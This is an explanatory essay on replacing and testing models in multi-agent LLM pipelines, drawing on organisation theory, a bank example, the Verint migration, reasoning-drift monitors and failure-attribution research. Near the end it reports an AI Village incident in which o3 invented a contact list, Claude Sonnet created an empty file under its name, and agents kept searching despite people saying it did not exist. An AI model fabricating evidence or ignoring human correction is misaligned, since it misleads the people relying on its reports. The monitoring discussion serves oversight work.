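Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, studied established professionals, using records of more than 38,000 heart bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 per cent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians usually worked at only one, so the researchers could compare how the same surgeon performed with different teams at almost the same time.

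They predicted each patient's chance of dying in hospital from the patient's condition, the surgeon's and hospital's earlier results, and how many bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at that hospital separately from those elsewhere. In their basic comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in operations at the same hospital went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the chance of death, from an average of about 1.8 per cent. A similar increase elsewhere went with a fall of 0.01 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

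Practice at a hospital improved surgeons' results there more than practice elsewhere did, which suggests that skill does not belong entirely to the surgeon. Familiarity may explain the gap, since experienced surgical teams can often work with very little talking. Influence may also explain it, since a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may get its best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano allowed for each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations, a rough measure of influence, the gap remained but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13).

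Surgeons were not randomly assigned to hospitals, and the data can't distinguish those who learned to work with a team from those who suited it from the start. Still, the study is good evidence that people's results depend partly on the surroundings where they have practised. As a rough parallel in AI, some specialised AstaBench agents gained little or nothing from GPT-5, even though that model did better in a general-purpose loop.

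### Where an agent system keeps its habits

An agent system can hold a repeated pattern of work in at least three places, and replacing a model affects each of them differently.

| Where the pattern is | Nearest human counterpart | When the bank replaces the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, formats and harness code | A written procedure | It stays, but the new model may follow it differently |
| Saved notes and transcripts | Files about earlier work | They stay, and can pass on the old agent's habits |
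| Trained weights | A member's habits | They go with the old model |

In an agent pipeline, the model's weights are the closest equivalent to the procedural memory that Cohen and Bacdayan describe. Engineers can't identify a model's habits by inspecting its weights, and in the TeamTR experiment a trained team performed worse after one set of weights was replaced with another. But unlike people in an organisation, who each have their own habits, four agents that run on the same model share one set of habits and all lose it when the provider retires that model.

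Lewis and colleagues found that groups of complete newcomers did better than groups with one newcomer, but this doesn't show that replacing all four agents is safer than replacing one. The explanation for the human result was that the remaining members clung to an old division of work. In a pipeline, much of that division is in the prompts and handoff formats, so a bank that replaces all four models but keeps instructions written around the old ones also keeps much of the old division.

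#### Doing the work without remembering it

The housing staff Feldman studied changed their routines because they remembered how the last round had gone. Many agents keep nothing from one session to the next, so they can't do this. Their pattern of work changes mainly when something outside them changes, such as the model, the prompt or the kind of task. In this respect they fit the older theory of routines better than the newer one.

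Surgeons improve at a hospital by operating there. A model can work for a thousand companies at once, but it gets better at a company's work only if somebody saves what it learned or trains it further. If a model fits one harness especially well, that fit comes from training or from engineers adjusting the harness, not from the kind of practice Huckman and Pisano measured.

Human teams also build up a memory of past successes, failures and expectations. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) compared simulated teams with real ones and found that coordination and the emergence of leaders were noticeably weaker among the agents. The agents exchanged few messages, so they had little chance to align their goals.

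Designers can add the missing memory. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) includes a software module called transactive memory, which stores a profile of each agent and a record of which teams have worked well. The system uses this module to divide tasks and assign roles. The module serves the same function as transactive memory in people, but it is a file that a newcomer can read and an operator can correct. It could also reproduce the failure that Lewis and colleagues found. If the bank replaces its analyst but keeps the old profile, the system will keep assigning work based on the previous analyst's profile.

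#### Is there anything to make a truce about?

Nelson and Winter's idea of a truce assumes that people bring their own interests to work. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, points out that agents don't defend their status, form coalitions or feel responsible for a result. He calls a group of agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like an organisation, it has to divide work, coordinate it and pass it across boundaries, but prompts, memory, tools and permissions hold it together instead of trust, employment and professional identity.

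Agents can still have conflicting goals if someone gives them conflicting instructions, and the Mythos 5 agents in Anthropic's conflict experiment usually reached a truce. But each group negotiated its own settlement in a single episode, whereas Nelson and Winter's truce is built into a procedure that people repeat, so they needn't negotiate again. A rule in the harness that settles which agent may write to a file serves a similar purpose, although its designer imposes it and the agents never have to agree.

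#### A rule that outlasts its makers

*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a team's way of working can survive when all its members are new. Teams of eight coding agents could propose rules after problems in their shared work. For example, after repeated trouble with changes to an interface between programs, one team required a review before anyone merged such a change. Once a rule had passed a check and been approved, the system turned it into code that could set priorities, send work to the right role and block work that lacked the required evidence. Agents could later revise or retire the rule.

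Du and colleagues then gave rules from earlier work to agents with empty memories and a new product to build. These agents received none of the earlier code or private histories. The team ran 30 trials of each version with GPT-5.6 Terra and measured how much of the software behaved correctly.

| What the new team inherited | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules as text | 34.6% |
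| The same text, with code that applied the rules | 41.2% |

The text of the rules alone accounted for more than half of the improvement, and enforcement added the rest. The figure for no rules comes from runs in the main study, not from a new control group. In that study, which covered ten software projects and three models, rule-making teams fully met 19.8 per cent of the groups of requirements, compared with 14.1 per cent for similar teams that couldn't make rules. The rule-making teams also used 70 per cent more tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra work they did.

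The inherited rules are an organisational memory in that they outlast the members who made them. They differ from the kind of memory that Nelson and Winter or Cohen and Bacdayan had in mind, because the agents had to state them explicitly before the system could store them. A human office that filed in triplicate also had seven stated steps, and its staff still needed judgement that wasn't in them. The newcomers had the written rules in two versions of the transfer test, but they never had a colleague who knew how the earlier team had applied them.

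The experiment also does not test the result of Lewis and colleagues, since every agent in the new team was new. A test would keep most of a team, with its saved memory, and replace one agent. It would be easier to run with agents than with people, because an experimenter can reset agents to the same saved state and repeat the task many times with either the old member or a newcomer, while people would remember the first attempt. The same design could compare a centralised group with a fully connected one, to see whether an orchestrator makes a replacement easier to absorb, as the central member did for Argote and colleagues' groups.

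### Theory tested and theory borrowed

Most of the other papers from 2026 use organisation theory for something other than replacement, and some use only its vocabulary. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that an agent with a limited context window is like a person with bounded rationality, March and Simon's idea that people have limited attention, memory and ability to calculate. It concludes that designers should improve reliability by structuring the group rather than by training individual agents. The analogy is reasonable but limited, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A developer can choose a model with a longer context window or better training, while a company can't give an employee a larger memory, and a better single agent often removes the need for a group.

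*Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory system can keep a simulated year at a software company coherent. The simulation had fifteen agents, a boss, managers and three departments. Weaker models gave too much work to some roles and too little to others. The organisation chart was part of the setting, and the results are not evidence about why real organisations have one.

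Liu also proposes his own theory, adapted from economists' work on why some transactions take place inside firms. It centres on the cost of making information usable across a boundary between agents. He calculates this cost for each event in a run as a weighted sum of terms for tokens and delay, the handoff itself, information lost in summaries, drift in meaning, checking and oversight. He simulated 8,000 tasks under seven arrangements and also used traces from real models. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse than ones where agents shared state.

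Part of that result follows from how Liu keeps score. His measure of efficiency is

efficiency = quality × chance of success / (1 + λ × cost)

where λ sets how much cost matters, and the cost includes the handoff costs that the theory is about. Suppose two arrangements both have a quality of 0.8 and always succeed, and λ is 1. If their costs are 0.25 and 0.6, their scores are 0.64 and 0.50, even though the work is equally good. An arrangement with more handoffs therefore loses points for having them, whether or not they damage the work. The measure may suit a company that has to pay for checking, but it makes the simulation a weaker test of the claim that handoffs make groups less capable.

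#### Managers and accountability

Other papers run tests that could prove an organisational idea wrong. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) changed only a manager's authority over the other agents' work, keeping the roles, prompts, tools, models and data the same. A panel of five models and an automatic check against the specification judged the results. The findings suggest that this authority may make the output worse, contrary to classical theories of organisation. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) likewise found that flat teams beat hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks. Diverse teams were often less accurate, though their members reflected more on the work. The study says that diversity has similarly mixed effects in human teams.

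*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares hierarchies with one another, so it doesn't show that a team needs managers. Hierarchies designed by people performed best, followed by those a language model designed with help from a critic, then those it designed without one. The human designs were more compact and gave each manager a similar number of subordinates. That fits the idea that balance matters, but the designs differed in several ways at once.

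Companies often name one person as accountable for each piece of work so that somebody answers for it. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) moved the "accountable" label from one agent to another without changing anything else about the team. Average scores hardly changed under voting and debate, where the software never read the label.

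Under a method called Blender, the software had the accountable agent write the final answer. Moving the accountable label from an agent running GLM-5.2 to one running DeepSeek raised the average score on a set of factual questions from 0.34 to 0.42, and the score rose in all three repeats. However, each repeat had only ten questions, and scores under a method that should have been unaffected varied by a similar amount, though in no consistent direction.

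The label affected the results by determining which model wrote the answer. A person who becomes accountable may check the work more carefully because errors now have consequences for them, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents did this. The better choice of agent also changed when the researchers used other models, so a company can't rely on a management textbook, or even on its previous team of agents, to make that choice.

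## How can a pipeline be tested and changed safely?

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained why some complicated systems can change one part at a time. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. One of his examples was a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat soon evens out within a room but moves slowly between rooms, so for a short time an engineer can study each room separately.

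In the bank's pipeline, how many errors the checker corrects depends on whether the extractor leaves a blank or writes a plausible number, so the bank should test the two together. The analyst can be much less dependent on the checker's behavior if the checker passes it only a table of figures.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Coupling is tight when steps follow one another with so little slack that nobody can intervene. Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but simple, universities as complex but loosely coupled, and nuclear power stations as both complex and tightly coupled.

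A shared model or a shared store of notes connects agents that have no direct link, so the bank's line of agents is less simple than it looks. The bank can remove some of these connections. It can also loosen the coupling, for example by holding each approved report for a day before anyone lends money based on it.

Perrow argued that any check added as a precaution is another part that can fail or mislead. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. A control-room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

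A check on figures can also do harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 figures are wrong and a check corrects 40 of them. If it also "corrects" 5 per cent of the 950 right figures into wrong ones, it adds about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58. A check of this kind helps only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e* is the share of figures that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the check corrects, and *f* is the share of right figures that it spoils. In this example the check does more harm than good once *f* exceeds 4.2 per cent.

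### Replacing the extractor

If the bank in the earlier example carefully tested the new extractor before it could affect any loans, it would find that the extractor lets more wrong figures reach the analyst.

The bank starts by recording how the whole line behaves now. It chooses past filings whose correct figures it knows, runs each one several times, and keeps every message as well as the final report. The sample has to be large. About 1 per cent of the figures that reach the analyst are wrong with the old extractor and 4 per cent with the new one. In a test of 100 figures, the new line would have a 9 per cent chance of making no more than one error, the number expected from the old line. With 1,000 figures, the expected numbers of errors are 10 and 40, so the two lines are much easier to tell apart. The figures should come from many filings, because those in a single filing are often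 wrong together.

Next, the bank writes down what each interface guarantees, including how the sender behaves when it fails. The extractor needs a stronger rule than "a number or a blank". It should leave a blank whenever it can't find a figure, and give the unit, period and page number for every figure it does find. Testing the new extractor on a few illegible pages would show that it breaks this rule.

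The new extractor then runs beside the old one on current filings, but the bank uses only the old one's results. Comparing the two extractors directly would favour the new one, so the bank also needs a second copy of the checker to compare what would reach the analyst. This copy must not be able to send emails or change records.

The bank should also look at individual figures. Out of 1,000, the new line might correct 8 of the old line's 10 errors and introduce 38 of its own. If an employee reads those 38 and finds that most come from scanned pages, the bank could keep the old extractor for scans. Rerunning the doubtful cases helps to distinguish real changes between the two lines from chance. If the bank can train the new model itself, it can also train that model to behave more like the old one before the swap, as in the TeamTR experiment.

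In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommended four stages for a release: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small supervised pilot, and full use with monitoring. They suggest multiplying a failure rate found in simulation by a safety factor, so a factor of 3 turns 2 per cent into 6 per cent, but choosing the factor is a matter of judgement. They warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely. The bank's pilot might cover one report in twenty, with an employee checking the figures against the filings. Each report should be handled by one version from start to finish, because a model that takes over halfway can continue the previous model's patterns of behaviour.

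The bank also needs a way to return to the old model if the new one causes problems. It can't do so once the provider has shut the old model down, so it has to finish the trial before the retirement date. Most of the developers in Kim's study failed to do this. Restoring the old model doesn't remove notes that the new one has written, so the bank should save a copy of the agents' memory before the switch. A rollback also can't recover loans that the bank has already paid out.

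### A migration at Verint

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a model replacement at Verint, which makes customer-service software. The product involved answers questions from supplied documents, mainly for call-centre staff, and handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Verint says it goes through a migration like this about once a year.

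Eleven models passed the company's checks on matters such as bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Two from OpenAI were then ruled out because they couldn't keep to the XML format the product requires. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until the team added examples to its instructions.

To compare correctness, the team needed an automatic grader, and graders make mistakes. Three people judged 146 answers together, without seeing the graders' verdicts, to measure how often each grader was wrong. On the company's own test questions, the best grader accepted about 90.5 per cent of right answers but also 37.5 per cent of wrong ones. If *c* is the true share of right answers, this grader accepts a share of

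0.905*c* + 0.375(1 − *c*)

A true improvement of 10 points therefore shows up as only 5.3. Casey and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis to correct for this and to account for the uncertainty from having so few human judgements. They dropped one public test set because it produced too few wrong answers to calibrate the graders.

The table shows the estimated change in correct answers compared with Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, with 90 per cent intervals. HotpotQA is a public set of questions.

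| Model | Company's questions | HotpotQA | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Main replacement |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Used where the product processes files |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Not chosen: dearer, and missing from some regions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Rejected as too slow |
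| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Rejected: no clear improvement |

The company did not choose the most accurate model, because it also had to consider price and where each model was available. Rewriting the instructions for the new model had no clear benefit. One automatically optimised prompt raised Nova 2 Lite's correctness by 8 points on the company's questions, but it also made the model decline to answer more often, and it did not improve results on HotpotQA.

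This is a good example of choosing a component when data is limited. The framework's six steps end with that choice, so a shadow run and a staged release would still have to follow. The framework also compares only averages, and the product's answers go mainly to call-centre staff, not to other agents.

### Should every model change suspend the agent?

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for financial institutions. Whenever the model behind an agent changes, the institution must suspend the agent immediately and readmit it only after it passes a new set of tests. Nobody may waive this requirement for agents in the top two of three risk tiers.

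An agent's tier depends on a score,

*R* = 0.6(*I* × *A*) + 0.4*T*

where *I* is the harm it could do (1 to 10), *A* is its autonomy (1 to 5), and *T* measures the danger of its tools, up to a limit of 20. The top tier starts at 28.5 and the middle tier at 15.2. If the bank rates its reviewer at 8 for harm, 4 for autonomy and 5 for tools, the score is 21.2, which puts it in the middle tier.

The agent is suspended because its monitoring stops working. The proposed monitor turns samples of the agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers, averages them, and raises an alarm when recent reasoning drifts too far from that average. A new model may word its reasoning differently, so the old average may no longer represent what is normal.

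Building a new average takes at least 500 sample runs for an agent in the top tier, 200 in the middle and 50 in the lowest, and people must read at least a tenth of them. Narayanan and Nagaraj don't estimate how much money or downtime this takes. If the bank's four agents share a model and are all in the middle tier, replacing the model requires at least 800 runs, and people must read at least 80 of them. At fifteen minutes each, the reading alone takes 20 hours, and the pipeline is stopped until the tests are finished.

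The rule protects against changes a provider makes without warning, though the proposed checks for a new version run only once a week in the lowest tier. For planned changes, the bank could avoid most of the downtime by testing the new model while the old one is still running. The tests also check each agent separately, so the new extractor would probably pass.

The supporting evidence is a simulation of 17 agents that used no language models. When one agent failed, the system blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it, as its rules guaranteed. The simulation doesn't show whether revalidation would catch faults in real agents.

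### Which step caused the failure?

When a report is wrong, the bank has to find out which agent to repair. Research on this problem usually starts with the Who&When benchmark, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains annotated failure records from 127 multi-agent systems, and the task is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method in the original study found the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the step in 14.2 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that finding the agent is easier because an agent may act several times in a run, and picking any of its steps gives the right agent.

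Progress since then has been uneven. *StepFinder* (2026) describes earlier language-model methods as promising for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, but too imprecise for identifying the step and very expensive to run. In October 2026, *ReplayRCA* still called the reported step accuracies on Who&When low. It also cites work showing that attribution is more accurate with complete records and an environment that can be rerun, so the bank has good reason to keep both. Attribution tools may help an engineer decide which messages to read first, but they aren't reliable enough to decide which agent to replace.

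Part of the difficulty is agreeing on what counts as the cause. Suppose a report wrongly states that a company's profit fell by a quarter.

| Step | What happened | Result of correcting only this step and rerunning the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher misspelled a director's name | The profit is still wrong |
| 2 | The researcher left out the change of accounting year | The report is right |
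| 3 | The analyst compared nine months with twelve | The report is right |
| 4 | The writer described a fall in profit | The report is right |
| 5 | The reviewer approved the report | The wrong report goes no further |

The misspelling is the first visible error, but correcting it would not have prevented the failure. *ReCast* (2026) calls a step a decisive error if correcting it and rerunning everything after it turns failure into success. The root cause is the earliest such step, which here is step 2. *ReplayRCA* instead gives credit for any diagnosis that leads to a successful repair, so naming step 3 would also count. When several steps could be the cause, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) selects the first one that made recovery difficult. That might not be step 2 if the analyst could still have opened the filing.

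These definitions depend on knowing what the agent should have done. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) assumes an oracle, a source that always supplies the ideal action. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model judge whether a repair would have worked, without rerunning anything. Its method follows Who&When, whose labels come from expert judgement. A high score on that benchmark therefore shows agreement with the experts, but not necessarily the ability to find a repair that works.

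A single rerun can also mislead. If the pipeline gets this company right in seven runs out of ten, with or without the misspelling, then correcting the misspelling and rerunning once will produce a correct report 70 per cent of the time, and the misspelling will seem to have caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with this by measuring how resampling a step changes the distribution of outcomes, though it validates the method only on synthetic cases.

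Some failures have no decisive step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this diffuse causation, meaning that harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. For example, neither the writer nor the reviewer makes a mistake when they wait for each other. With better records, the bank could see how the standstill arose, but it wouldn't find an agent at fault. Two separate errors can cause similar trouble if each is enough to spoil the report, because the report is still spoiled after only one is corrected.

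### Advice from two Australian reports

The Gradient Institute prepared both the 2025 report and its August 2026 successor with support from the Australian government. The two reports share several authors, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

The 2025 report is mainly about how to test. Besides staged testing, it recommends repeated runs, comparisons with a single agent, and recalibrating automatic graders against human judgement whenever the system or the grader changes. These are sound measurement principles, but the report doesn't test whether organisations that follow them have fewer failures.

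The 2026 report sorts systems by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or no common authority. The bank's pipeline belongs in the first group until it exchanges messages with an agent that a customer or supplier controls. For each kind of failure, the report lists possible safeguards, some with more support than others, and leaves the choice to the organisation.

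| Recommendation | Support in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Fixed formats for handoffs | Barrak's 2025 study of a planner, an executor and a critic, plus counts of failures and engineers' experience |
| A mixture of models | *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), where two models that were both wrong agreed about 60 per cent of the time |
| Prompts that reduce conformity, such as adding a dissenter | *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied how models follow a majority |
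| Planting faults at handoffs | General guidance on testing |
| Restoring an earlier state | A reasoned proposal, with no experiment cited |

The evidence for mixing models shows that shared errors are a problem, but doesn't show that mixing solves it. The report also describes a case where mixing didn't prevent a shared error. In 2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment with models from several companies, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist.

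### What should the bank pay for first?

The table compares five safeguards, drawing on experiments from earlier sections as well as the two reports.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | Fixed records survived a change of model almost perfectly in Goyal and Ray's test | Design work, and some models can't keep to the format | A wrong number can fit the format |
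| Access to original sources | A trusted copy of the previous value raised recovery from 8 to 67 per cent in Chen and colleagues' test | More text to read and wider access to data | The agent has to look, and the source may be wrong |
| Independent checks | A check after the researcher caught 75.4 per cent of altered figures in Singh and Pawar's test | Extra model calls and false alarms | The checker may share the agent's errors |
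| Varied models | Good evidence of shared errors, little that variety prevents them | More instructions to maintain and more retirement dates to track | Different models can still make the same mistake |
| Planted-fault tests | They show where a known error travels | Many runs and some staff time | They don't show how often errors arise naturally |

Access to the filings looks like the best first change, because it also makes the checks more useful. A check immediately after the extractor should come next. Stricter checking soon requires many more tokens. The strictest mode of Xie and colleagues' lineage-tracking defence used 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result as the mode that used the fewest, for five more percentage points of protection. Varied models can wait, particularly if the bank wants them for voting, because shared errors limit the benefit of each extra voter.

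Planted faults show whether the other safeguards work, though they don't prevent errors themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest in the 2025 report that a company insert a single wrong figure into an isolated copy of the system, add up what the mistake would have cost, and time how long a manager takes to trace it. The 2026 report recommends also testing human reviewers by slipping known errors into their normal queue. If the bank's employees find an error when they have an hour to look but miss it on an ordinary afternoon, they have too many reports to review.
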